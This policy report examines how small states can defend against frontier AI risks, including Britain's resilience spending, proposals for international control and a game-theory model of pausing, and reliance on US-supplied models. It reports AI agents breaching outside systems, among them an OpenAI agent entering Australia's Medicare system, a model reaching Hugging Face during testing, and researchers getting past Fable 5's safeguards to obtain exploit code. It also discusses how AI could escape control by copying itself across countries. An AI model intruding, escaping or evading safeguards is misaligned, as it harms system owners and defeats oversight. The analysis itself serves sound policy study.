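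This is sound advice for a ministry that still runs unsupported software, but it does not show that a country can manage without frontier AI. NCSC NZ said in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*, published on 23 June, that it was itself using frontier models to understand the risks. It has also briefed 300 local specialists on them, according to B2B News (2026).

Access to frontier models matters most for software makers, security researchers and national cyber agencies. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October to protect them, after AI found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites use. A ministry could protect itself by taking its site offline and installing the fix, but somebody with a capable model had to find the flaws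 before criminals did. A small state can benefit from such work if those who do it share it promptly.

*Months, not years away*, published by Insurance Business, cites a New Zealand government document from February 2026 in which 80% of private-sector experts said their organisations lacked basic cyber hygiene for the systems that control physical equipment.

### Britain's resilience measures

Britain announced a large package of domestic defences in October 2026. The Treasury published the sums for it on 24 October but did not say how many years they cover.

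| Programme | New money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing advanced models and developing technical standards |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Using AI to detect and track biological threats |
| Surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65 million | Spotting outbreaks and developing treatments for priority pathogens |
| National vulnerability centre | £70 million | Using AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy |
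| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Using AI agents in cyber defence |

The vulnerability centre and cyber shield together cost £130 million. Significant cyberattacks cost about £14.7 billion a year, according to British government research cited in SCL's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill introduced to parliament* (2025). The two programmes would pay for themselves if they prevented about 0.9% of one year's losses, though it is too early to know whether they will.

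Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that an existing central monitoring service helped cut the time government bodies took to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. This is a great improvement, but still slow if attackers need only hours. Officials also used frontier AI in a series of internal events to find more than 400 software flaws, which public bodies then fixed.

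The new legal powers are much less certain. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to amend a cyber security bill before Parliament so that it covers loss of control and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objects that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on AI developers. Polo adds that the reporting rule might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an attack. Such a rule would not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach.

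Much of the advice to businesses is voluntary. In April the government invited companies to sign a Cyber Resilience Pledge and offered £90 million to strengthen the defences of small and medium-sized ones. Signatories make their boards responsible for cyber security, join a free warning service and require suppliers to hold a basic security certificate, according to the Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government*. Voluntary schemes may fall short because, as Jackson's paper suggests, a company has less reason to pay for protection if a badly defended supplier can still bring it down.

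Britain's defences also depend on American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are giving the biosecurity lab up to £200 million in credits to use their models. Even well-funded testers can lose access to new models. The AI Security Institute resumed testing frontier models only in October, after the Trump administration had blocked testers outside the United States from using them.

### AI institutes in Australia and Singapore

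Australia's AI Safety Institute began as an advisory body with A$30 million in funding. According to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, it had no legal powers and relied on existing regulators to enforce the law. Good Ancestors asked 139 experts in AI safety and policy what would stop them from working at the institute. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reports that 90% named an overly bureaucratic culture and more than half named funding below A$10 million a year. The original budget would last three years at A$10 million a year.

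A small institute can save money by working with a larger one. Under a May 2026 agreement, the British and Australian institutes share research, testing methods and information about what new models can do, and may exchange staff, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

After the Medicare breach, the Australian government went further and announced plans in November for an AI safety regulator. The regulator could penalise companies for breaching safety obligations, refusing independent checks or failing to report cyber incidents quickly. The institute would carry out the checks. The plan would fill much of the gap in the law that Australians for AI Safety publicised in 2025. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the skilled testers would come from. The government has yet to turn the plan into law.

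In 2024 Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute. The centre had been founded two years earlier with S$50 million. It has worked with other countries' institutes on testing models in languages other than English. This is a sensible speciality for a small state, because developers have less reason to check how well their safeguards work in Malay or Tamil than in English.

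### When adoption increases exposure

Fast adoption can undermine domestic defences. In May the Five Eyes agencies advised organisations never to give AI agents broad access to sensitive data, and to consider whether simpler automation would be enough. Libatique explains in *Five Eyes warning* that agents bring security and accountability risks that earlier software did not. A month later the same agencies urged organisations to use AI for defence. The two pieces of advice are compatible, but following both takes skilled staff. Jackson cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which only one in five companies had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

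Security can also encourage adoption. The CBI, a British employers' group, says companies will adopt AI faster and more widely if they are confident it is safe. RUSI makes a similar argument about public trust. Both arguments are plausible, though neither group gives figures.

Fast adoption and stronger defences conflict most directly over manual fallbacks. If the AI that helps read X-rays fails, radiologists can read scans without it, though some patients will wait longer. If a permit office replaces 100 officials with AI agents and ten supervisors, almost nobody can issue permits when the agents fail. Keeping another 30 trained officials would allow the office to handle urgent cases, but it would give up about a third of the staff savings. An organisation's exposure often depends more on whether it can still do the work another way than on how much AI it uses.

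Jackson argues that resilience can make adoption more profitable in the long run. A country that adopts advanced AI first also starts paying for its accidents first, and a later adopter that controls those costs better could eventually overtake it. In Jackson's illustration, the follower's accident costs are 5% lower than the leader's. If AI brings each country benefits B and costs the leader C every year, and the follower starts d years later, their total gains after t years are:

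```
leader   = (B − C) × t
follower = (B − 0.95C) × (t − d)

the follower catches up when
t = d × (B − 0.95C) / (0.05C)
```

Suppose a country adopts AI two years after the leader, and the annual benefits are 100. If accidents cost the leader 90 a year, the follower catches up after about six and a half years. If they cost 50, it takes 42 years, and if they cost 10, it takes 362. Waiting is therefore a good strategy only if accidents consume most of the benefits, or if the delay makes a country far safer. Jackson considers the costs of AI incidents so far relatively modest, which favours adopting now. A government can still be careful by starting with uses that are easy to reverse, and by giving agents control over payments or power supplies only after testing the fallbacks.

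A country that is resilient to accidents can still lose access to foreign AI. After the American restrictions of June 2026, the Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia's interests* argued that the country needed its own AI capability and more research funding, which would benefit the scientists the Academy represents. An agency can protect itself against losing access more cheaply with a local substitute model or a manual fallback.

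### Risks that domestic defences cannot reach

Loss of control is the hardest risk to manage at home, although a government can act against its gradual form. Bernardi and colleagues describe companies, ministries and armies handing AI more and more decisions because it seems cheaper or better, until people can no longer oversee those decisions. A country can limit automation in high-stakes work, require human approval, protect whistleblowers and remove AI systems that make bad decisions. These rules become harder to enforce if competitors abroad gain an advantage by ignoring them, or if auditors need AI to understand what other AI has done.

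A sudden loss of control in a foreign laboratory is much harder to defend against. The dependent state cannot inspect the training, stop the release or shut down the data centre. Patching would help against a system that used known flaws, as it does against human attackers, but much less against one that found new flaws faster than people could fix them and copied itself to computers in many countries. Jackson deliberately excludes such extreme cases from the argument for resilience.

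The Medicare breach was far milder, but it shows how little warning a country might get. Australia's defence minister said the agencies that oversee the country's cyber security were among the best in the world. An agent from the American company OpenAI still got into a government system, and the company took months to notify the authorities.

Domestic measures do little about the causes of some other dangers. Fuel reserves in New Zealand would not prevent a war that stopped trade, and retraining Filipino call-centre workers would not bring back income that had moved to the United States.

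Adaptation also takes time. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. The Five Eyes agencies expect AI to transform cyber risk within months. To give others time to prepare, Bernardi and colleagues recommend that developers release powerful models in stages. Hospitals, for example, could then fix their systems before attackers had the same tools, but the decision to stage a release belongs to developers and the governments that regulate them.

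## The case for international control of frontier AI

A country's own defences might limit the damage from an AI system that escaped a foreign laboratory, but only rules binding that laboratory could make an escape less likely. In September 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave a similar reason for supporting international oversight of frontier AI. He said that because the risks cross borders, "effective safeguards will require international cooperation", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

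The case for international control depends on three assumptions: that a failure abroad could do serious harm at home, that domestic defences could not contain that harm, and that international rules would make such a failure less likely. Recent events only partly support the first. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems during testing. These intrusions show how outsiders could be harmed, but none caused a disaster, so they do not show how severe the harm might be.

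The third assumption is the least tested, because no binding international rules for frontier AI exist. Developers' own methods may not be enough. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that there is "no reliable evidence" these methods "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

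The case for controlling frontier AI where it is developed is strongest for the risk of people losing control of AI and for dangerous abilities that future models may have. It is weaker for open-weight models that people have already downloaded, because no treaty can recall them. Safety rules also would not stop the US government from withdrawing a model from foreign customers.

### The Norwegian-Finnish call

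Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026. They and the other signatories made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
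- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The 22 original signatories were Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and 21 leaders and ministers from 20 countries (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United Arab Emirates also signed, although it needs American permission to buy chips, so a government can align with Washington and still ask for international control.

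The United States, China and Britain did not sign the call. France was also missing from the original list, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) still listed it as absent the next day, along with Japan and India. By then the Dutch government had published a version listing 21 countries. The call remains open to new signatories.

The signatories left most of the difficult questions open. Hindustan Times points out that their call is not binding, and that they did not create an agency, define the thresholds or set up a global testing regime. They asked for "mandatory" testing without saying who would compel companies to test. Testing before deployment would also come too late for some failures. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face during a test, so preventing a similar escape would require rules on how laboratories isolate unreleased models.

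The Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch objects that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, during which companies could carry on as before. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing European law and computer-crime laws, with prison sentences or fines in the billions. This would be quicker but would leave other countries dependent on prosecutors in Brussels and Washington. Governments could do both, since enforcing existing laws does not prevent them from negotiating a treaty.

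### What has followed

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the call on the day it came out. The next day President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt at a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026). In February the United States and Paraguay had cast the only votes against a UN scientific panel on AI, which 117 countries supported. AP (2026) quotes an American diplomat as saying the country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence.

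A smaller group, including some of the signatories, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain joined France, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* lists Japan among the signatories, but BetaKit does not.

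The Paris Call is more specific than the September call. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a shared public repository, and developers promised ways to shut down their systems. Governments agreed to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. That could matter a lot to a small state, which might now have to seek compensation in a foreign court. But the commitments are voluntary, and Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology specialist at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that such agreements do not work without regulators to follow up.

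On 12 November the British and Norwegian AI ministers signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They committed to "explore" cooperation on computing infrastructure, defence, security testing, international governance, research policy, and AI's links with other technologies. Norway could learn from Britain's testers. The statement does not mention the September call or a new international institution, and it creates no legal obligations. Britain has therefore agreed to discuss the governance of advanced AI with Norway, but it has not endorsed Norway's proposal.

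Two weeks later a UN committee voted on a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military uses of AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 79 votes in favor, 57 against and 47 abstentions. The United States objected, and so did the EU, even though von der Leyen had signed the call. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that Russia had introduced the draft. Governments that want an international institution evidently disagree about what the UN should do.

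British prime minister Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to agree on a compact covering human control of AI, transparency and independent verification. Britain is about to take over the G20 presidency, but the leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long to act. According to a Politico analysis reported in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, the compact would need American and Chinese approval, and few people know what form it would take.

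### An agency modelled on the IAEA

Støre has compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA, founded in 1957, sends inspectors into nuclear facilities to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Accascina argues in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (2026) that these inspections give people in countries without nuclear programmes an assurance those countries could not provide alone.

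Accascina complains that the UN has focused on how countries use AI and has no technical staff who can examine the companies that develop it. British and American government testers already evaluate frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers, and Accascina asks why the other 191 UN members should not have the same assurance. Developers might cooperate because passing an international test would give them a credential to show customers and regulators.

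The comparison with nuclear inspections has an important weakness. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons, and the IAEA mainly inspects countries that have promised not to acquire them. An AI agency would have to inspect companies in the two most powerful states, the United States and China, at the request of countries that have no such companies. Both governments would have to admit foreign inspectors to laboratories they regard as vital to their security.

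The agency would also need to decide when to act. It could use a threshold based on training compute, such as the 10²⁶ operations in California's law. Compute is fairly easy to measure, but if better methods keep halving the amount needed for a given ability every eight months, in two years a developer could match a model trained at today's threshold with an eighth of the compute. A capability threshold would instead depend on what a model can do. For example, states might agree to meet when a model succeeded in half its attempts at a simulated network intrusion that takes an expert twenty hours. The strongest models had already passed that level in July 2026. But testers can miss abilities, because a model that fails a test might succeed with better instructions or tools.

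To verify that states and companies are keeping their promises, inspectors could compare the chips and electricity in a large data centre with what its owner had declared, then examine records of what the chips were doing. Examining the records is the hardest step, because the same chips can serve hospitals and later train a prohibited model, and the records would contain commercial secrets. Chip manufacturing is concentrated enough to make large shipments traceable, but smuggling would make any register of chips incomplete.

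### A moratorium on superintelligence

Some campaigners want to halt the most dangerous AI development. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American advocacy organisation, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The Norwegian-Finnish signatories did not ask for a slowdown. The AI company employees who signed an open letter in July 2026 did not ask for one either, but Fortune (2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case it became necessary.

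The usual objection is that a country that paused would hand the lead to its rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to argue that pausing can nevertheless be in a state's own interest. Their model has two states, each of which chooses to race or pause, and four main variables:

- The capability gap (Δ) is how far one state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0, where the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
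- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C) falls on everyone. A safe win is worth 1, so a C of 3 means that a catastrophe is three times as bad as winning safely is good.
- Technological uncertainty (σ) makes the result of the race less predictable.

A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, and one that races has a safety level of 0.85, which means a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. If s is a state's own safety level and r is its rival's, its expected payoff is:

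```
P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]
```

When both states race or both pause, the leader's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is 50% if they are level. Racing while the rival pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). If the two are level and σ is 0.1, this raises the racing state's chance from 50% to about 82%.

Suppose the two states are level and the winner takes everything. If both pause, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses expects 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is less than 0.5 when C exceeds about 1.6, so above that value the best response to a rival that pauses is to pause too. If the rival races, pausing is the best response only when C exceeds about 8.9, because the state that pauses gives up most of its chance of winning and could still suffer the catastrophe.

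The paper's formulas give these thresholds for level rivals under different assumptions:

| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.1, 15% risk | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| The loser of a safe race gets 30% of the winner's benefit | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| 5% risk instead of 15% | C above 2.9 | C above 5.2 |

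Roussel and colleagues call the possible outcomes four "worlds". In the first row of the table, both states race if C is below 1.6 (Preemption), and both pause if it is above 8.9 (Safe Harmony). Between those values, each state will pause only if it trusts the other to pause (Trust). Inspections could help most in this range, because they would give each state a reason to trust the other.

The fourth world, Subversion, arises when one state is far ahead. If the leader has a 95% chance of winning when both states race or both pause, it will pause however bad a catastrophe would be. Racing while the leader pauses raises the rival's chance of winning from 5% to about 19%, so the rival will race unless C, the harm from a catastrophe, is above about 3.9.

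Roussel and colleagues' 15% figure is a rough estimate based on surveys in which 38 to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. Those researchers were not estimating the risk from a single state's racing programme. In this model, taking more risk also makes a state faster, so lowering the risk to 5% raises one threshold in the table and lowers the other.

A more serious simplification is the assumption that pausing removes all risk and that a state that pauses can still win the race safely. If extra time made superintelligence only somewhat safer, pausing would be less attractive. States in the model also choose only once, whereas real governments could abandon a pause later. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that adding more competitors would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

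The paper also argues that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, citing polls, expert statements and the 2023 AI summit in Britain. These are evidence of growing concern, but they do not establish a value for C, and the American government has since become openly hostile to international control. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the prohibition. The model shows that racing is not always rational, but it cannot show whether pausing is now rational for the United States and China.

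### What changes for a country that is not racing

Estonia has no chance of winning, so only the second half of the payoff formula applies to it:

```
if both competitors pause:  1 − W
if both competitors race:   0.85(1 − W) − 0.15C
gain from a mutual pause:   0.15(1 − W + C)
```

In this model, a country that cannot win the race gains from a pause whenever a catastrophe would do it any harm, because it gives up nothing when others pause. A competitor has to weigh that harm against its chance of winning. This explains why support for control might be stronger in Norway or Kenya than in the United States, even if everyone agreed about the danger.

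The result assumes that waiting does no harm and that Estonia doesn't care who wins, and both assumptions may be wrong. Patients could die while a pause delayed a medical discovery, and a poor country might lose more from slower growth than a rich one would. As a NATO member, Estonia would probably prefer an American victory, and an American pause that China ignored would cut the American chance of winning from 50% to 18%.

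Suppose Estonia expected half as much benefit from an American win as the United States did, and none from a Chinese one. It would then favour a unilateral American moratorium only if C were above about 4.4, half the American threshold. An ally could therefore sensibly support a mutual moratorium but oppose a unilateral one. The ally has no move of its own in the model, which does not cover whether it could influence the two competitors.

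### Could control lock in the leaders' advantage?

Critics fear that the countries already ahead would write the rules to keep others behind, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty is an obvious precedent. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) cites a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly in the Global South, were not represented in any of seven major AI governance initiatives. Such countries can turn to alternatives like China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which Mills reports started in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries.

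A treaty might require a licence to train any model above a certain level. OpenAI and Alibaba could afford the lawyers and safety tests, but a group of South Korean or Indian developers might not be able to. If the treaty also banned open-weight releases above that level, a Kenyan hospital could be unable to run a better model on its own machines. The Norwegian-Finnish signatories recognised this danger and asked governments not to widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, but they did not say how to avoid widening it.

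Accascina replies that smaller countries are already shut out. After the export directive of June 2026 took Anthropic's best models offline, the US Department of Commerce let about a hundred American institutions regain access to the most capable one, and no other government had a say in the decision. This is a good argument against the present arrangement, but it does not show that a treaty would be fairer, because an agency dominated by the United States and China could ration access in the same way. Small states would need real influence over how the agency set thresholds and the right to see its test results.

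The effect on competition also depends on the kind of limit. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a mutual pause does not change the leader's chance of winning. A ceiling on capability could help the countries behind, because they could keep improving their models up to it while the leaders had to stop. Better training methods would also make the ceiling cheaper to reach. A licensing system would help these countries much less, because the leaders could continue to advance. However, a ceiling would eventually leave more countries just short of a prohibited system, and inspectors would have to watch all of them.

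## Can a country rely on AI supplied by an ally?

Governments are far from agreeing on international rules for sharing access to frontier AI, so a dependent state that wants the best models has to get them from a producer state, usually an ally. If the supply is dependable, the country can adopt AI quickly and spend little on alternatives, but if the ally might cut it off, the country needs a substitute for the imported model in every important service that uses it. The best evidence on how dependable this supply is comes from June 2026, when an American order made two of the most capable models unavailable worldwide, one of them for more than two weeks.

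### Abandonment, entrapment and control of hubs

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder described the general problem in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). A member of an alliance fears both abandonment, where its ally leaves or fails to help when it matters, and entrapment, where its ally drags it into a conflict over interests it does not share. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. A country that commits itself firmly is less likely to lose its ally's support, but will find it harder to stay out of the ally's quarrels. Snyder thought the balance depended above all on which partner needed the alliance more.

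A country that relies on an ally's AI risks abandonment, which would mean losing a model or the chips to run it, and entrapment, which can start with the conditions it accepts for access. The United Arab Emirates cut AI ties with China to get American chips, and Iranian drones later hit American-owned data centres on its territory. The EU has tried to limit its concessions. While it was seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos in July 2026, a European Commission spokesman said that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

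In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how a country can gain control over others through global networks for money and data, which tend to run through a few hubs. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over it and institutions capable of using that authority. It can then cut other countries off (the "chokepoint effect") or observe what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect"). One of the paper's main examples is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

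A frontier model used over the internet is also a hub, because the company that runs it can refuse a customer at any moment and receives every question the customer asks. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic has also promised to tell the US government about significant patterns of misuse. These are reasonable security measures, and there is no public evidence that American agencies have used them to watch allied governments. But US authorities could use the CLOUD Act to obtain a foreign ministry's questions during those 30 days.

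A country escapes some of a supplier's control by running a model on its own machines. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* points out that a supplier can still influence how customers use a model after delivery, through software updates, monitoring and conditions of use. It predicts that American control will be strongest where an American company continues to host the model.

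### The diffusion framework

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It divided the world into three tiers according to how freely each country could buy American AI chips:

- The United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand, could buy them with few restrictions.
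- Most other countries, including Singapore, Estonia and the United Arab Emirates, had a national limit equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips up to 2027. Small orders and approved data centre operators had separate allowances.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none.

The framework also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. Estonia and Poland were in the second tier, with no guarantee of supply, even though the United States had promised to defend them as members of NATO.

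Most of the requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. The formal repeal came only in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Countries in the second tier benefited from the change, but Washington had announced limits on their access to chips and then dropped those limits within four months.

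### The withdrawal of Mythos and Fable

A year later the main dispute was over access to models. In early April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software before criminals could exploit them. On 2 June the company said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries could join once they met its security requirements.

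Anthropic did not name the countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays a Financial Times report that named 14 of them, all friendly to the United States. The 14 included New Zealand, the Netherlands, India and South Korea, but not Singapore, Estonia or the United Arab Emirates.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to anyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. The government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

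On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that immediately required it to have a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use either model. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

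The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, the order took Fable 5 away from allies even though attackers could get the same capability elsewhere. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making this claim, but other researchers could repeat its tests.

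Access returned in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anyone | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Approved American organisations |
| 1 July | Anyone | Approved American organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

The exemptions of 26 June covered a list of organisations and their foreign employees. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that every organisation on the list was American. A Canadian engineer at a listed American power company could therefore use Mythos 5, but a Canadian power company could not. The EU had been offered Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and lost the offer within days.

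On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The Commerce Department no longer required a licence for Mythos 5, but foreign organisations still had to wait for it while Anthropic coordinated with the government. In practice, the government could still influence who used the model without the order.

### An untested legal power

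In June, the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence and takes effect without public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two new steps in the June letter, which treated a model itself as a controlled technology and using the model over the internet as an export.

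The second step is particularly doubtful. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using cloud software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

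Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, finds the legal basis plausible but criticises the lack of standards for using it. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the United States certainly has the hub, but it is unclear how much legal authority it has over foreign users. This uncertainty did little to protect those users in June, because Anthropic complied with the government's order within hours and the government lifted it before any court had overturned it.

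### American policy since July

The US government has continued to influence who gets new models first, often through requests to developers. In June it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names the company had shared with officials. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models, a choice developers had previously made. CNBC relied on two people familiar with the matter, but a White House official denied that the government approves companies' releases.

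Britain then lost some of its early access. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing models with partners. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, which only American organisations could use, but the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In October the administration dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters relayed in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

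American chip rules changed again on 19 November. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the new rule repeals the diffusion framework, including its controls on model weights. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials suspect that chips reach China through those countries. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt in these five countries, so a Singaporean company needs a licence for chips that Amazon could install in Singapore without one. Chips going to the United Arab Emirates also need licences, unless the transaction involves only preapproved organisations.

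In countries that remain free of this requirement, such as the Netherlands, a data centre's choice of customers can still affect its supply. American suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide companies based in China or other embargoed countries with more computing power than about 760 H100 chips supply. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that a supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use if the data centre will not share information from its customer checks. This gives the United States some power to observe foreign data centres as well as to cut them off.

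### What the quick restoration shows

These events could mean that the United States can revoke its allies' access whenever it likes, or that American companies and allied governments have too much at stake for a cut-off to last.

Some evidence supports the second reading. The order lasted only 18 days. Rozenshtein wrote at the time that the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Sacks defended the order in mid-June but two weeks later warned against restricting access to the best American models, as Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports. G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access, and the administration later reversed its request about British testing.

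But the return of Fable 5 is weak evidence of allies' influence. Americans had lost the model too, so the government had reason to restore it even if no ally had complained. Lutnick attributed the decision to a new assessment of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time.

Mythos 5 is a better test because the government could treat American and foreign users differently. American organisations got it back first, and in September they were again the only ones with the newest version. These cases are few and all involve models with unusual hacking abilities, so they do not show that Washington would put allies behind Americans for an ordinary model that summarises patients' records.

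Competition does little to restrain the United States yet. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Leicht says that no other country, including China, is close enough in data centres or chip production to make the administration hesitate. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing for Lawfare, argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading and put the American AI economy on a shaky foundation. They may be right in the long run, but a president can impose restrictions well before foreign customers have a better supplier.

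The 19 days without Fable 5 are about 5% of a year. Cloud companies commonly promise that a service will be available at least 99.9% of the time, which allows less than nine hours of interruption a year. A hospital could not accept a 19-day interruption in a system it needs to treat patients. But Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days, so few customers can have depended on it. Withdrawing a model that hospitals had used for a year would do far more damage, so Washington might be more reluctant to order it.

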